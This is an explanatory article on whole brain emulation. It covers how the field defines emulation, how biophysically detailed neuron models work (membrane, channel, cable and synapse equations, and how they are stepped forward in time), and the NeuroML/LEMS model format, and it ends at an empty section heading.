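# Whole brain emulation: how far biophysically detailed network models get toward simulating a brain

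## What whole brain emulation asks of a model

Whole brain emulation, informally called uploading, is the proposal to build a computer model of a particular brain that behaves as that brain does, and for the same internal reasons. *Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008), a roadmap from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the definitions the field still uses. It proposed scanning a brain in fine detail, turning the scan into software, and running the software on a computer big enough to hold it. Neuroscientists want emulations for experiments that are impossible on a living brain, clinicians want to test treatments on them, and some people hope they will lead to AI systems that are easier to align with human values. In *Building Brains on a Computer*, the physician Schons reports coming to the subject with that last hope but now holding it less firmly.

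One route to whole brain emulation starts from computational neuroscience. For decades, modellers have written equations for the electrical currents in single neurons, given those neurons the branching shapes seen under microscopes, and joined them into networks. Such models are called biophysically detailed. Whether a large enough network of this kind, wired correctly, would count as an emulation depends partly on how the term is defined. The main definitions require less detail within each cell than one might expect, but more in other respects.

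### Neurons, and how many there are

A neuron is a cell that passes signals to other cells. Branches called dendrites collect input, and a thin fibre, the axon, carries output away. At rest, the voltage inside the cell's membrane is roughly 70 millivolts lower than outside. The membrane contains ion channels, proteins with a pore that lets particular charged atoms through, mainly sodium, potassium, calcium or chloride. Many kinds of channel open and close depending on the voltage across the membrane. If input raises the voltage enough, sodium channels open and sodium flows in, which raises the voltage further and opens more sodium channels. Within about a millisecond those channels shut, potassium flows out and the voltage drops back. This pulse, called a spike or action potential, travels along the axon without fading.

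An axon usually meets another cell at a synapse, a narrow junction. When a spike arrives, the axon releases a chemical called a neurotransmitter, which opens channels in the other cell and raises or lowers its voltage. A neuron with thousands of synapses adds up thousands of these changes across dendrites of different lengths and thicknesses, and an input's effect can depend on where it arrives. Some pairs of neurons also pass current directly through pores called gap junctions. Neuromodulators such as dopamine spread more widely and alter how whole groups of neurons respond. Synapses strengthen, weaken, appear and disappear with experience, which neuroscientists call plasticity.

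The standard account does not fit every animal. In the worm *C. elegans*, only a few neurons seem to spike, and most motor neurons appear to work by graded changes of voltage (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, 2025).

The worm has about 300 neurons. An adult fruit fly has about 140,000, a mouse 70 million and a human 86 billion, according to the Allen Institute's article *How far are we from a human brain simulation*. The fly has nearly 500 times as many neurons as the worm, the mouse 500 times as many as the fly, and the human about 1,200 times as many as the mouse. The number of synapses grows faster than the number of neurons. The website accompanying the survey *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives about 6,200 synapses for the worm and 50 million for the fly, which is about 20 per neuron in the worm and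 350 in the fly. For the mouse, it gives 500 million synapses per cubic millimetre in a brain of 420 to 460 cubic millimetres. If that density held throughout the brain, a mouse neuron would have around 3,000 synapses on average.

### Simulation and emulation

The term "emulation" comes from computer science. An emulator lets a laptop run games written for an old console by reproducing the console's low-level functions, which produce everything the games do on screen. Sandberg and Bostrom apply the idea to brains. In their usage, a simulation reproduces a system's outward results, while an emulation reproduces its internal causal dynamics at some suitable level of description.

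A footnote in the roadmap defines simulation and emulation formally. Let x(t) be the state of the brain at time t and I its input. The next state is x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and the output is O(t) = g(x(t)). A model has its own state X(t), update rule F and output function G. The model simulates the brain if, starting from nearly the same state and receiving the same inputs, it gives the same outputs within a tolerance. It emulates the brain if, in addition, F is the same as f, up to a one-to-one relabelling of states. The relabelling is needed because a computer stores numbers and a brain does not, so F and f can be compared only by which state leads to which.

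Sandberg and Bostrom point out that the definition is too demanding if taken strictly. Even a system of three neurons can be chaotic, so two copies that start out almost identical soon diverge, and no model could track a real brain for long. Their softer version requires the model's errors to be smaller than the brain's own noise, so that the model follows a course the original might have taken. When a model is tested against an animal, wrong firing rates or wrong responses to a stimulus therefore count against it, but a failure to match every spike after a few seconds does not.

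Zanichelli and colleagues adopt the same distinction and illustrate it with a diary. A language model trained on one person's diary may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well. If prompted about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, though, it will most likely invent something plausible. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there was none. The diary holds far too little information to determine the state of the brain that wrote it, and most recordings of brain activity have the same limitation to a lesser degree. Neuroscientists also use "simulation" more loosely, for any run of a model on a computer. The word has its narrower meaning only when contrasted with "emulation".

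### How far down the detail must go

Every emulation leaves something out. A console emulator can ignore the currents in the console's transistors because the machine's logic depends only on whether each transistor is on or off. Sandberg and Bostrom's proposal for whole brain emulation depends on a similar property of the brain, which they call scale separation. There must be some level between atoms and whole brain regions below which the details don't affect what happens above. Scale separation holds in a laser, where the behaviour of the light can be predicted without following each atom, but not in a turbulent fluid, where the small eddies can't be left out. If the brain has no such level, they concede, whole brain emulation is infeasible. Experimenters have influenced an animal's sensory decisions by stimulating individual neurons, which is some reason to worry that small-scale details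 matter.

The roadmap describes where the cut-off might lie using a scale of eleven levels, adapted from one that John Fiala introduced at an Oxford workshop in May 2007. From level 4 to level 10, each level includes everything in the previous one and adds to it.

| Level | Name | What the model represents |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Computational module | High-level information processing, as in classic AI |
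| 2 | Brain region connectivity | Regions as modules, joined by a species-wide map |
| 3 | Analog network population | Time-averaged activity of neurons or groups of neurons |
| 4 | Spiking neural network | Firing, and the changing state of synapses |
| 5 | Electrophysiology | Ion channels, ion concentrations, currents, voltages, modulation |
| 6 | Metabolome | Concentrations of metabolites and neurotransmitters |
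| 7 | Proteome | Protein concentrations and gene expression |
| 8 | States of protein complexes | How proteins are assembled |
| 9 | Distribution of complexes | Where they sit inside the cell |
| 10 | Single molecules | Random behaviour and position of each molecule |
| 11 | Quantum | Quantum interactions in and between molecules |

Point neurons belong to level 4. A point neuron is a model neuron with no shape, usually consisting of one or two equations and a threshold for firing. Multi-compartment models belong to level 5. They divide a neuron into compartments, short pieces that the modeller treats as each having a single voltage. The compartments are joined by electrical resistances, and each has its own ion channels. Many detailed models reach level 5 only in part, because the level also includes modulation, which most models still omit, according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

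An informal poll at the workshop put the level needed for emulation at 4 to 6. Two participants were more optimistic about coarser models. Two others thought that elements of levels 8 and 9 might be necessary at first, although a mature emulation could run mostly at levels 4 and 5. Fiala argued that level 4 is the minimum for capturing what is specific to an individual brain, and that the computing done by ion channels, signalling molecules inside the cell and chance events at synapses probably requires level 6 or deeper. Some others wanted at least level 5 for individual properties. Compartment models are therefore in the middle of the range that the workshop thought likely. This is weak evidence for them, because the participants were giving opinions about an experiment that nobody had done, and the thirteen named in the roadmap include an economist and several philosophers.

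Coarse models need little computing but a lot of understanding, because the modeller has to know what a brain region computes before writing it down. Fine models need less understanding but far more data and computing. Sandberg and Bostrom favour fine models. They expect that, given a database of the brain's parts and the local rules by which they change, the behaviour of the whole should emerge, whether or not anyone can explain it. They describe emulation as the logical conclusion of biologically realistic modelling, but note that such modelling has a chronic weakness, an abundance of free parameters to set.

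The roadmap rates a model's performance and its level of detail on separate scales. Near the bottom of the performance scale are a parts list and a complete scan, which are only milestones. A "functional brain emulation" produces a good range of the activity typical of a brain, such as slow-wave sleep. A "species generic" emulation shows the species' full range of behaviour and capacity to learn. An "individual" emulation resembles the brain it came from more than it resembles any other, so that one could recognise a familiar animal in it. Models of small volumes of tissue count as partial brain emulations, and most biophysically detailed networks are at best candidates for that label.

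### The definitions of 2025

Seventeen years after the roadmap, Zanichelli and colleagues tried to turn these ideas into criteria that can be applied to actual models. They treat a brain as "whole" when more than 90 percent of its neurons are included, but on their website they set the threshold at 95 percent of the neurons across 95 percent of the volume. A 2024 model of the fly brain contains a little over 127,000 neurons, about 91 percent of the total, so it meets the first threshold but not the second.

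The survey also rated existing models from 0 to 3 on ten dimensions, and none scored highly on all of them. *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models*, written for general readers by Schons, the survey's project lead, sets out the main scales in steps.

| | Lowest step | Simple | Complex | Faithful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extent | Tiny circuit or none | One brain area | Most or all of the brain | Whole brain with a virtual body |
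| Connectivity | Random | Simple rules | Complex rules | Wiring traced from actual tissue |
| Neurons | Undefined units | Non-spiking | Spiking point neurons | Spiking multi-compartment neurons |
| Plasticity | Fixed connections | Short-term changes | Medium-term changes | Full growth and pruning |
| Timing | No time steps | Hundreds of milliseconds | Tens of milliseconds | Milliseconds or less |
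| Cell types | One | Excitatory and inhibitory | Many neuron subtypes | Diverse neurons and other cells |
| Neuromodulation | None | One modulator | Several | Interacting systems with feedback |

The right-hand column describes what Schons calls a biologically faithful emulation, which is a personal and demanding working definition. The survey's own threshold is much lower. A "minimal brain emulation", as Zanichelli and colleagues summarise it, must cover approximately all neurons, follow an accurate connectome (a map of which neurons connect to which, down to single synapses), represent the diversity of cell types, use at least point neurons, and work at the timescale of spikes. It does not require compartments, plasticity or neuromodulation. The last two omissions are surprising, since brains rely on plasticity to learn and on neuromodulation to fall asleep.

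Biophysically detailed models can exceed one of the minimum requirements on this list and still fail others. A network model of mouse cortex with hundreds of compartments in every neuron goes well beyond the minimum for neuron detail, but if it covers a cubic millimetre and draws its connections from statistical rules, it fails on coverage and wiring. A whole-fly model made of point neurons connected according to a traced connectome can come much closer to qualifying. That does not make the fly model the better account of how neurons work. Zanichelli and colleagues say that meeting the minimum only makes a model a candidate, and they treat faithfulness, meaning how closely its predictions match the animal, as a separate quantity. They regard the question of which biological details are essential as strictly empirical, so their minimum could turn out to be too low.

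### What the evidence has to settle

Judging a detailed model means asking whether its detail is right, whether anyone has validated it, and whether it can run at the scale of a brain.

A model can include unnecessary detail or omit something it needs. A neuron with a thousand compartments may do nothing in a network that a well-chosen point neuron could not do, in which case the extra equations add computation without any benefit. Or the model may lack something that no number of compartments will replace, such as neuromodulators, gap junctions or glia, the brain's non-neuronal cells. A model can also include the correct types of ion channel but the wrong amount of each.

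Validation means testing a model against measurements of real tissue other than those used to build or tune it. Zanichelli and colleagues describe two such tests. One is to predict neural activity held back from the fitting, and the other is to have the model drive a simulated or robotic body and compare its movements with the animal's. They also want a third test, predicting what happens when an experimenter interferes with the circuit. This third test ought to count the most for an emulation, because a model that gives correct outputs for the wrong reasons may repeatedly match undisturbed activity and still make wrong predictions when someone silences a group of neurons. Checking that two simulators give the same answer from the same model file is also useful, but it tests only the software.

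Scale depends partly on computing power. The computer must update each compartment's voltage and channel states many times per simulated millisecond, so a more detailed model can cover less of the brain on the same machine. Sandberg and Bostrom assume that some practically realisable computer could handle the lowest level an emulation needs. Success at scale is the easiest kind to announce and to misread, because a model with guessed wiring runs as fast as one with measured wiring.

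## How a biophysically detailed neuron model works

A biophysically detailed model starts from an equation for one small patch of cell membrane. Models of a dendrite, a whole neuron or a network use many copies of that equation, with different parameter values and extra terms that couple each copy to others.

### A patch of membrane

The membrane is a thin layer of fat with salty fluid on both sides. Charged atoms can't cross the fat, so charge collects on its two faces as it does on the plates of a capacitor. Modellers generally assume a capacitance of 1 microfarad per square centimetre, as Hines and Carnevale (1997) do in *The NEURON Simulation Environment*, which describes NEURON, a widely used program for running such models. Some channels stay open at every voltage and let charge leak through. Electrically they amount to a resistor wired to a battery, and the battery's voltage E is the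 level at which the cell rests. Any current I that enters the patch either charges the capacitor or leaks away, so

C dV/dt = I − (V − E)/R

where V is the voltage inside relative to outside, C the capacitance and R the leak resistance. A steady current raises V towards E + IR, quickly at first and then more slowly, and V covers 63 percent of the distance in a time τ = RC, the time constant. A larger patch has more capacitance and proportionally less resistance, so its size cancels out. With a membrane resistance of 20,000 Ω·cm² and the usual capacitance, τ is 20 milliseconds. If two brief inputs arrive 5 ms apart, 78 percent of the first one's effect remains when the second arrives, and the two add up. At 100 ms apart less than 1 percent remains.

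### Channels that open and close

A leaky patch can't produce a spike. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the spike in the giant axon of the squid, and detailed models still use their form. For each kind of channel the current is a maximum conductance, times the fraction of channels open, times the distance of the voltage from the reversal potential, which is the voltage at which the flow of that ion changes direction. For potassium:

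I = gK · n⁴ · (V − EK)

Here gK is the conductance with every potassium channel open, and EK is the reversal potential, about −80 millivolts. The variable n is the probability that one "gate" in the channel is open, and it changes according to

dn/dt = (n∞(V) − n) / τn(V)

At any voltage, n moves towards a target value n∞ at a speed set by the time constant τn. Hodgkin and Huxley measured how n∞ and τn depend on the voltage.

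Hodgkin and Huxley chose the fourth power to match the shape of the currents they recorded. As *The Long Journey from Animal Electricity to the Discovery of Ion Channels* recounts, the potassium current rose in an S-shaped curve after a delay, but fell at once, and much faster, when the voltage went back. They supposed that several charged particles in the membrane all had to move before ions could pass, while one particle moving back was enough to stop the flow. The fourth power fits both the slow start and the faster fall. When n climbs from 0 towards 1, it reaches 63 percent after one time constant, but n⁴ reaches only 16 percent. When n decays towards 0, n⁴ falls four times as fast.

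Sodium works the same way with two kinds of gate: the open fraction is m³h. The m gates open quickly when the voltage rises, and the h gate closes more slowly. In the interval between, sodium rushes in and the cell spikes. Adding up the sodium, potassium and leak currents gives the full equation for a patch:

C dV/dt = I − gNa·m³h·(V − ENa) − gK·n⁴·(V − EK) − gL·(V − EL)

No threshold appears anywhere in it: the feedback between voltage and sodium channels is enough to produce the spike.

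Current models keep this scheme and add channels. *How to train your neuron* (Tar, Sáray et al., 2026) describes a model of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory type, from the CA1 region of the rat hippocampus, with thirteen types of channel. For most of them, the target value follows an S-shaped curve whose midpoint and steepness experimenters can measure directly. The model's main spike-ending potassium channel has its midpoint at 0 mV and a slope factor of 9 mV. With four gates per channel, about one channel in ten thousand is open at −20 mV and two thirds are open at +20 mV, so this channel type has little effect except during a spike.

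The simple proportional law fits the calcium current badly because calcium's concentration outside the model cell is 40,000 times its resting concentration inside. Tar and colleagues instead use the Goldman–Hodgkin–Katz equation, which takes both concentrations into account. They also track entering calcium in a thin shell beneath the membrane, because it opens some potassium channels.

The location of the channels also matters. In this model, sodium channels are 40 times denser in the axon than in the cell body, so spikes start in the axon. One potassium channel is about seven times denser 400 µm out along the dendrites than at the cell body.

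### Joining the patches into a cell

To give the cell a shape, the modeller writes a patch equation for each compartment, usually a short cylinder of branch, and adds the current that reaches it from its neighbours through the fluid inside the branch. For compartment j, with neighbours k:

Cj dVj/dt + Iion,j = sum over k of (Vk − Vj) / rjk

The left side is the current leaving through the membrane, partly by charging it and partly through channels. The right side is the current arriving from neighbouring compartments, where rjk is the resistance of the fluid between the centres of compartments j and k. The two sides must be equal because charge is conserved. A compartment has two neighbours in the middle of a branch, one at a sealed tip, and three at a fork.

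Textbooks often say that a compartment has the same voltage throughout. Hines and Carnevale think this makes the approximation sound cruder than it is. The equation needs only the voltage at each centre, and it amounts to drawing straight lines between centres. The resulting error shrinks with the square of compartment length, so doubling the number of compartments cuts it to a quarter. As the length goes to zero, the equations for a leaky branch without active channels merge into one, the cable equation:

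λ² ∂²V/∂x² = τ ∂V/∂t + (V − E)

The length constant λ measures how far a steady voltage spreads along a branch. It equals √((d/4)·(Rm/Ra)), where d is the branch's diameter, Rm the membrane resistance and Ra the axial resistivity (the resistance of the fluid inside). For a dendrite 2 µm thick, with Rm of 20,000 Ω·cm² and Ra of 150 Ω·cm, d/4 is 0.00005 cm and Rm/Ra is 133 cm, so λ is √(0.0067 cm²), or 0.82 mm.

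If an electrode holds one end of a very long dendrite at a fixed voltage above rest, the excess falls off as e^(−x/λ) with distance x, the solution that Holmes (2014) discusses in *Space (Length) Constant, Lambda, in Neuronal Signaling*. A signal that fluctuates fades sooner, because the membrane's capacitance absorbs current whenever the voltage changes. At 100 cycles per second, nearly thirteen times as much current goes into charging the membrane as leaks through it. For the 2 µm dendrite:

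| Distance from the input | Steady voltage remaining | 100 Hz fluctuation remaining |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 mm | 78% | 53% |
| 0.5 mm | 54% | 20% |
| 1 mm | 29% | 4% |

A synapse's effect lasts a few milliseconds to tens of milliseconds, so it has both slow and fast components. By the time it reaches the cell body, it is smaller and more spread out. Real dendrites also fork, end, and contain channels that can boost or damp a passing signal, so the table gives only a starting point.

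How quickly the voltage fades along a dendrite determines how many compartments the model needs. Treating the voltage as a straight line between compartment centres is accurate only if the compartments are short compared with the distance over which the voltage changes, and that distance is shortest for fast signals. The rule in NEURON's *Using the d_lambda Rule* limits each compartment to a tenth of the length constant at 100 Hz. For the example dendrite that length constant is 326 µm, so compartments can be up to 33 µm long. Half a millimetre of dendrite then needs sixteen, which the program rounds up to seventeen because an odd number puts one centre exactly at the midpoint. Thinner branches need shorter compartments, and 10 mm of dendrite 1 µm thick would take more than 400. A typical neuron has hundreds of compartments, according to *Error Analysis and Quantification in NEURON Simulations*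 (Casalegno, Cremonesi and colleagues, 2016). Since the rule is only a guide, a careful modeller also halves the compartment length and checks that the answer stays the same.

The main uncertainty in this calculation is in its inputs. Hines and Carnevale give the axial resistivity of mammalian neurons as about 200 Ω·cm. Tar and colleagues use 50 Ω·cm, which is in line with recent estimates, and they needed this low value to reproduce how signals spread in their cell. With 50 Ω·cm, the example dendrite has a length constant of 1.41 mm instead of 0.82 mm, and 70 percent of a steady voltage remains after half a millimetre instead of 54 percent.

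Spines, the tiny knobs on dendrites where most excitatory synapses sit, shorten the length constant by adding membrane. Tar and colleagues give the side branches of their cell 3.5 spines per µm, which would add about 65 percent to the membrane area of a 2 µm dendrite. Modelers often leave the spines out and multiply the dendrite's capacitance and leak by 1.65 instead. The time constant then stays at 20 ms, but the length constant drops to 0.63 mm.

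### Synapses

Neurons in a network model affect each other mainly through synapses. When a cell spikes, the simulator NEURON sends each of the cell's target synapses an event that arrives after a delay, usually without simulating the spike's travel along the axon.

In the simplest synapse, such as the one in *Untangling Basal Ganglia Network Dynamics and Function*, the event makes a conductance g jump by a fixed amount, after which g decays exponentially. The current is g·(Erev − V), where Erev is the synapse's reversal potential. More detailed models subtract a fast exponential from a slow one, so that the conductance rises smoothly before it decays. The synapses in *Community-based reconstruction and simulation of a full-scale model of the rat hippocampus* have typical values. The excitatory neurotransmitter glutamate opens AMPA channels, with a rise time of 0.2 ms, and NMDA channels, with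 a rise time of 2.93 ms. Both reverse at 0 mV. Inhibitory GABA-A channels rise in 0.2 ms and reverse at −80 mV. In a cell resting at −70 mV, the driving force is therefore 70 mV for excitation and only 10 mV for inhibition. An inhibitory synapse that barely changes the voltage can still weaken excitation, because the conductance it opens drains away current that excitatory synapses bring in.

NMDA channels also depend on voltage, because magnesium ions plug them at rest. A widely used formula, which *Hierarchical Afferent Connectivity Drives Population-Wide Bursting Dynamics in a Computational Model* applies, gives the unplugged fraction as

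u(V) = 1 / (1 + e^(−0.062·V)·[Mg]/3.57)

with V in millivolts and the magnesium concentration in millimoles per litre. At a concentration of 1, the unplugged fraction is 4 percent at −70 mV, 23 percent at −40 mV and 51 percent at −20 mV. The current at −40 mV is three times that at −70 mV, even though the driving voltage has shrunk from 70 to 40. Inputs that arrive together on one branch can therefore produce more than the sum of their separate effects, which is the kind of computation a neuron without branches can't reproduce directly. The size of the effect depends on which curve the modeller picks. Tar and colleagues fitted a new one, in order to match several experiments at once, and it leaves only 13 percent of the channels unplugged at −40 mV.

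A synapse's strength also changes from one spike to the next. *Quantifying Repetitive Transmission at Chemical Synapses* describes the random version of the Tsodyks–Markram model, the standard account of these short-term changes. In this model, a synapse has N release sites, each holding one vesicle (a packet of neurotransmitter) or none. When a spike arrives, each filled site releases its vesicle with probability u. A site that has released its vesicle stays empty until a new one docks, after an average time τD. Each spike also raises u to u + U(1 − u), and between spikes u decays back to its resting value U with time constant τF.

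These numbers determine whether a synapse weakens or strengthens under repeated use. If U is 0.5, vesicles take 500 ms to replace, and u relaxes almost immediately, the first spike empties half the sites, and the response to a second spike 50 ms later is on average 55 percent as large, which is called depression. If U is 0.1, vesicles take 50 ms to replace, and u takes 500 ms to relax, the second response is about 75 percent larger than the first, which is called facilitation. A depressing synapse mostly transmits the start of a burst of spikes, while a facilitating one mostly transmits the later spikes.

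Vesicle release is random, so identical spikes have different effects. At a release probability u of 0.5, a synapse with one release site releases nothing on half of all spikes, and a synapse with five sites releases nothing on 3 percent of them. In *Modeling and simulation of neocortical micro- and mesocircuitry*, Isbister, Ecker and colleagues (2026) adjust the average number of vesicles in a model of rat cortex until responses vary from trial to trial about as much as recorded ones. They also let single vesicles escape without a spike and make the release probability depend on the calcium concentration outside the cell. Each class of synapse in their model has eight parameters. An earlier model in *Cortical reliability amid noise and chaos* has random release at each of its 36 million synapses, and needs this and two other sources of noise to reproduce the responses of recorded neurons.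 Each set of random numbers gives a different run of such a model, so its spikes can match an animal's only statistically, which is all that the softer definition of emulation in the 2008 roadmap requires.

### Moving forward in time

These equations have no exact solution for a realistic cell, so the computer advances them in small steps. In the simplest method, it works out every current from the present voltages, then updates each voltage as if those currents stayed constant for the whole step. In the 2 µm dendrite with seventeen compartments per half millimetre, this fails for steps longer than about 0.013 ms. The resistance through the membrane of one compartment is some 770 times that between neighbouring centres, so neighbours even out their voltages very fast. With a longer step, the computed voltage overshoots, then overshoots further in the opposite direction, and the error grows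 without limit. This problem, called stiffness, gets worse as compartments get shorter, and halving their length cuts the longest safe step to a quarter.

NEURON uses an implicit method, backward Euler by default, which stays stable however long the time step is. It calculates the current between two compartments from their voltages at the end of the step. Those voltages are not yet known, so the program must solve for the voltages in all the compartments at once.

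Solving N simultaneous equations generally takes a number of operations proportional to N³, which for 400 compartments means tens of millions at every time step. Because a neuron's branches never form loops, a method Hines found in 1984 reduces this to a number proportional to N, the same as for an unbranched cable with as many compartments. The compartment at the tip of a branch exchanges current with only one neighbour, so the program can write the tip's voltage in terms of the neighbour's and eliminate it from the equations. It repeats this inwards until one equation is left, solves that, and works back out to the tips.

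The voltage and the gates also depend on each other nonlinearly, which makes them difficult to solve for together. NEURON's more accurate setting, a variant of the Crank–Nicholson method, computes them at alternating moments half a time step apart. It updates each using the known value of the other, so every equation it solves is linear.

Modellers commonly use a time step of 0.025 ms, or 40,000 steps per simulated second. This is short enough to follow the fastest gates in the Hodgkin–Huxley equations, which take about 0.1 ms to respond. Halving the step halves the error in the backward Euler method and should cut it to a quarter in the Crank–Nicholson method. Casalegno and colleagues found that the better rate disappeared in practice because spikes reach synapses in the middle of a step and because the program evaluated the voltage dependence of NMDA channels with an out-of-date voltage.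 In a test dendrite with one fork, they recovered the full rate by stopping and restarting the calculation at each spike's arrival and adding one correction for the NMDA term.

Numerical errors of this kind are the easiest to control, because the modeller can always shorten the step and compare the results. The modeller cannot check the measurements behind the model this way. For example, Casalegno and colleagues cite a study in which staining shrank brain tissue by about 10 percent across a slice and 25 percent through its thickness before the dendrites were traced.

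### Counting the variables

The state of a model is the set of numbers the computer must store to continue a run. A dendritic compartment in Tar and colleagues' cell has sixteen of these numbers, fourteen for the gates of its channels and one each for voltage and calcium. A cell with 300 such compartments would need about 4,800.

Synapses can need more variables. One excitatory synapse with separate AMPA and NMDA conductances takes two for each conductance, plus one for the release probability and one for the filled sites. At 3,000 synapses, roughly the average for a mouse neuron, that comes to 18,000. NEURON can reduce this by letting several inputs share one set of conductance variables. Modelling the spines explicitly adds far more, because the CA1 cell has 29,602 of them and giving each a neck and a head would mean nearly 60,000 extra compartments. Tar and colleagues therefore used the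 area correction in most runs, although they found that it failed to reproduce how inputs combine nonlinearly.

Parameters are the numbers that stay fixed during a run. Tar and colleagues took the cell's shape from a published reconstruction and most channel properties from published experiments, then used an algorithm to fit 21 parameters to recordings. Most of the 21 are channel densities, and some of these could fall anywhere in a very wide range based on the experiments. For one potassium channel in the axon, the algorithm searched densities from 0.000001 to 0.1 siemens per square centimetre, a 100,000-fold range.

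### The point neuron for contrast

The leaky integrate-and-fire neuron, the most common point neuron, takes the first equation of the leaky patch and uses it for the whole cell. Multiplied through by R, it reads

τ dV/dt = (E − V) + R·I

The modeller then adds a rule that when V reaches a threshold, the model registers a spike, sets V back to a reset value and holds it there for a short refractory period. For example, a model neuron might have a time constant of 20 ms, a threshold 15 mV above rest, a reset to rest and a refractory period of 2 ms. If a constant current would raise V to 20 mV above rest in the absence of spikes, this neuron fires about 34 times a second. If the current can raise V by only 14 mV, it never fires.

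Apart from its synapses, this integrate-and-fire neuron has one state variable and six parameters. Simulating it also takes fewer time steps. The integrate-and-fire simulations in *Network-State Modulation of Power-Law Frequency-Scaling in Visual Cortical Neurons* used steps of 0.1 ms and gave the same results at 0.01 ms. However, the neuron's inputs have no location. An input 1 mm out on a dendrite affects the cell exactly as one on the cell body does, unless the modeller weakens it by hand, and two neighbouring inputs cannot boost each other. Experiments that compare the two kinds of model are needed to show whether networks lose anything important through this simplification.

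### What the equations leave out

Some omissions, such as a missing type of channel, are choices that a modeller with better data could reverse without changing the method. Others are built into the formalism.

The equations normally include no chemistry except calcium. A living neuron makes new channels and removes old ones, its enzymes alter the channels it has, and neuromodulators act largely through chains of molecules inside the cell. The model represents all of this with constants such as gK. This omission separates level 5 from level 6 on the roadmap's scale of detail. NEURON has a separate module for chemical reactions and diffusion, which *Modeling reaction–diffusion processes in simplified to complex astroglial branchlet geometries* describes, but the modeller has to supply the molecules, their reaction rates and their effects on the channels.

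The cell's shape is fixed too. A synapse can strengthen during a run, since that changes only a conductance, but a dendrite can't grow a spine or lose a branch. The cable equation also simplifies the shape by letting voltage vary only along a branch, not across its width. Casalegno and colleagues cite simulations that included variation across the width. The cell's spike trains differed significantly from those of the ordinary model when most synaptic input arrived at the far end of the dendrite, but were statistically indistinguishable when it arrived near the cell body.

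The standard equations treat the fluid outside the cells as having the same voltage everywhere. In tissue, the currents of many neurons flow through that fluid and create small voltage differences, which electrodes record and which affect nearby membranes. A simulator can calculate these differences after a run is finished, but then they have no effect on the simulated cells. To let neurons affect each other this way, a NEURON user must connect them through an extra electrical circuit.

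## NeuroML, NEURON and NetPyNE: what shared formats and simulators guarantee

Any two programs that solve the cable and channel equations correctly should get nearly the same answer for the same cell. For a long time modellers could hardly check this, because each simulator had its own language. A cell written for NEURON would not load in GENESIS, another simulator, so comparing the two meant rewriting the cell by hand. Rewriting introduces mistakes, and *Open Source Brain* (Gleeson, Cantarelli and colleagues, 2019) lists the common ones: typing errors in equations and parameters, wrong unit conversions, inconsistent temperature corrections, and neuron shapes that change when a traced cell is converted to another format.

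Rebuilding a model from the published article is often no easier. According to *Challenges in Reproducibility, Replicability, and Comparability of Computational Models and Tools*, articles on chemical signalling at synapses often left out equations, parameter values or inputs, and some did not name the simulator. The best count comes from systems biology, which models chemical reactions in cells. In *Reproducibility in systems biology modelling*, Tiwari, Kananathan and colleagues (2021) tried to reproduce 455 published models and failed for 49 percent when using the article alone. According to *Model Integration in Computational Biology*, 12 percent of the total could be reproduced after trial-and-error corrections or with help from the original modellers, and 37 percent could not be reproduced at all. Detailed neuron models have more parts to describe than reaction schemes do, so there is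 little reason to expect them to be easier to reproduce.

### From a description to a definition

NeuroML, the Neural Open Markup Language, is a shared format for neuron and network models. Gleeson, Crook and colleagues presented the first full version in *NeuroML* (2010). It used XML, a text format of nested, labelled elements, and had three levels: neuron shapes, then channels and synapses, then networks. A version 1 file recorded structure and parameter values but not equations. It could label a channel as Hodgkin–Huxley type and give its parameter values, but the label was defined in a document for human readers. Each simulator's developers had to program the behaviour themselves, and a new kind of channel required an update to the standard and to every simulator that supported it.

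NeuroML version 2 put the equations into machine-readable form using the Low Entropy Model Specification (LEMS), a language that Cannon, Gleeson and colleagues (2014) developed for the purpose in *LEMS*. The language separates a type of model from its instances. A "ComponentType" holds the equations, the names and physical dimensions of the parameters, and rules such as what happens at a spike. A "Component" supplies the parameter values. Software can read these definitions and generate code for NEURON or another simulator. A modeller who needs an unusual synapse can define it in LEMS without waiting for a new version of the standard.

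The fragment below defines the potassium channel of the squid axon, places it on a cell and makes a population of 100 such cells. It omits the cell's shape, capacitance and other channels for brevity.

```xml
<ionChannelHH id="squidK" species="k" conductance="10pS">
  <gateHHrates id="n" instances="4">
    <forwardRate type="HHExpLinearRate" rate="0.1per_ms"
                 midpoint="-55mV" scale="10mV"/>
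    <reverseRate type="HHExpRate" rate="0.125per_ms"
                 midpoint="-65mV" scale="-80mV"/>
  </gateHHrates>
</ionChannelHH>

<cell id="axonPatch">
  <biophysicalProperties id="membrane">
    <membraneProperties>
      <channelDensity id="allK" ionChannel="squidK" ion="k"
                      condDensity="36mS_per_cm2" erev="-77mV"/>
    </membraneProperties>
  </biophysicalProperties>
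</cell>

<network id="net">
  <population id="patches" component="axonPatch" size="100"/>
</network>
```

The four instances of gate n give the n⁴ in the potassium equation. Instead of a target value and a time constant, the fragment gives the rate α at which closed gates open and the rate β at which open gates close. The two forms are equivalent, since n∞ = α/(α + β) and τn = 1/(α + β). The label HHExpLinearRate refers to a LEMS definition, which says that

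α = 0.1 · x / (1 − e^(−x)), with x = (V + 55)/10

in units of 1/ms, and HHExpRate gives β = 0.125 · e^(−(V + 65)/80). At −65 mV, α is 0.058 and β is 0.125, so n settles at 0.32 with a time constant of 5.5 ms, and 1 percent of the channels are open. At 0 mV, 68 percent are open in the steady state. Cannon and colleagues note that almost all Hodgkin–Huxley-type models build their rates from just three expressions, these two and an S-shaped curve, so a small library of definitions covers most published channels.

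The cell refers to the channel by name and gives its density and reversal potential, and the population refers to the cell by name. A full network would add "projections", which list the synapses between populations. Because each part is defined separately, ten kinds of cell can use one channel file, and a correction to that file applies to all of them.

LEMS defines processes at a single point, such as a channel, a synapse or a neuron without a shape. As of 2014, it did not describe how to calculate the voltage across a whole branching cell, which detailed models depend on. A NeuroML file can list the cell's segments and specify how many compartments each unbranched stretch should have, but the simulator has to supply the cable equation and the method for solving it.

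### The programs that run the models

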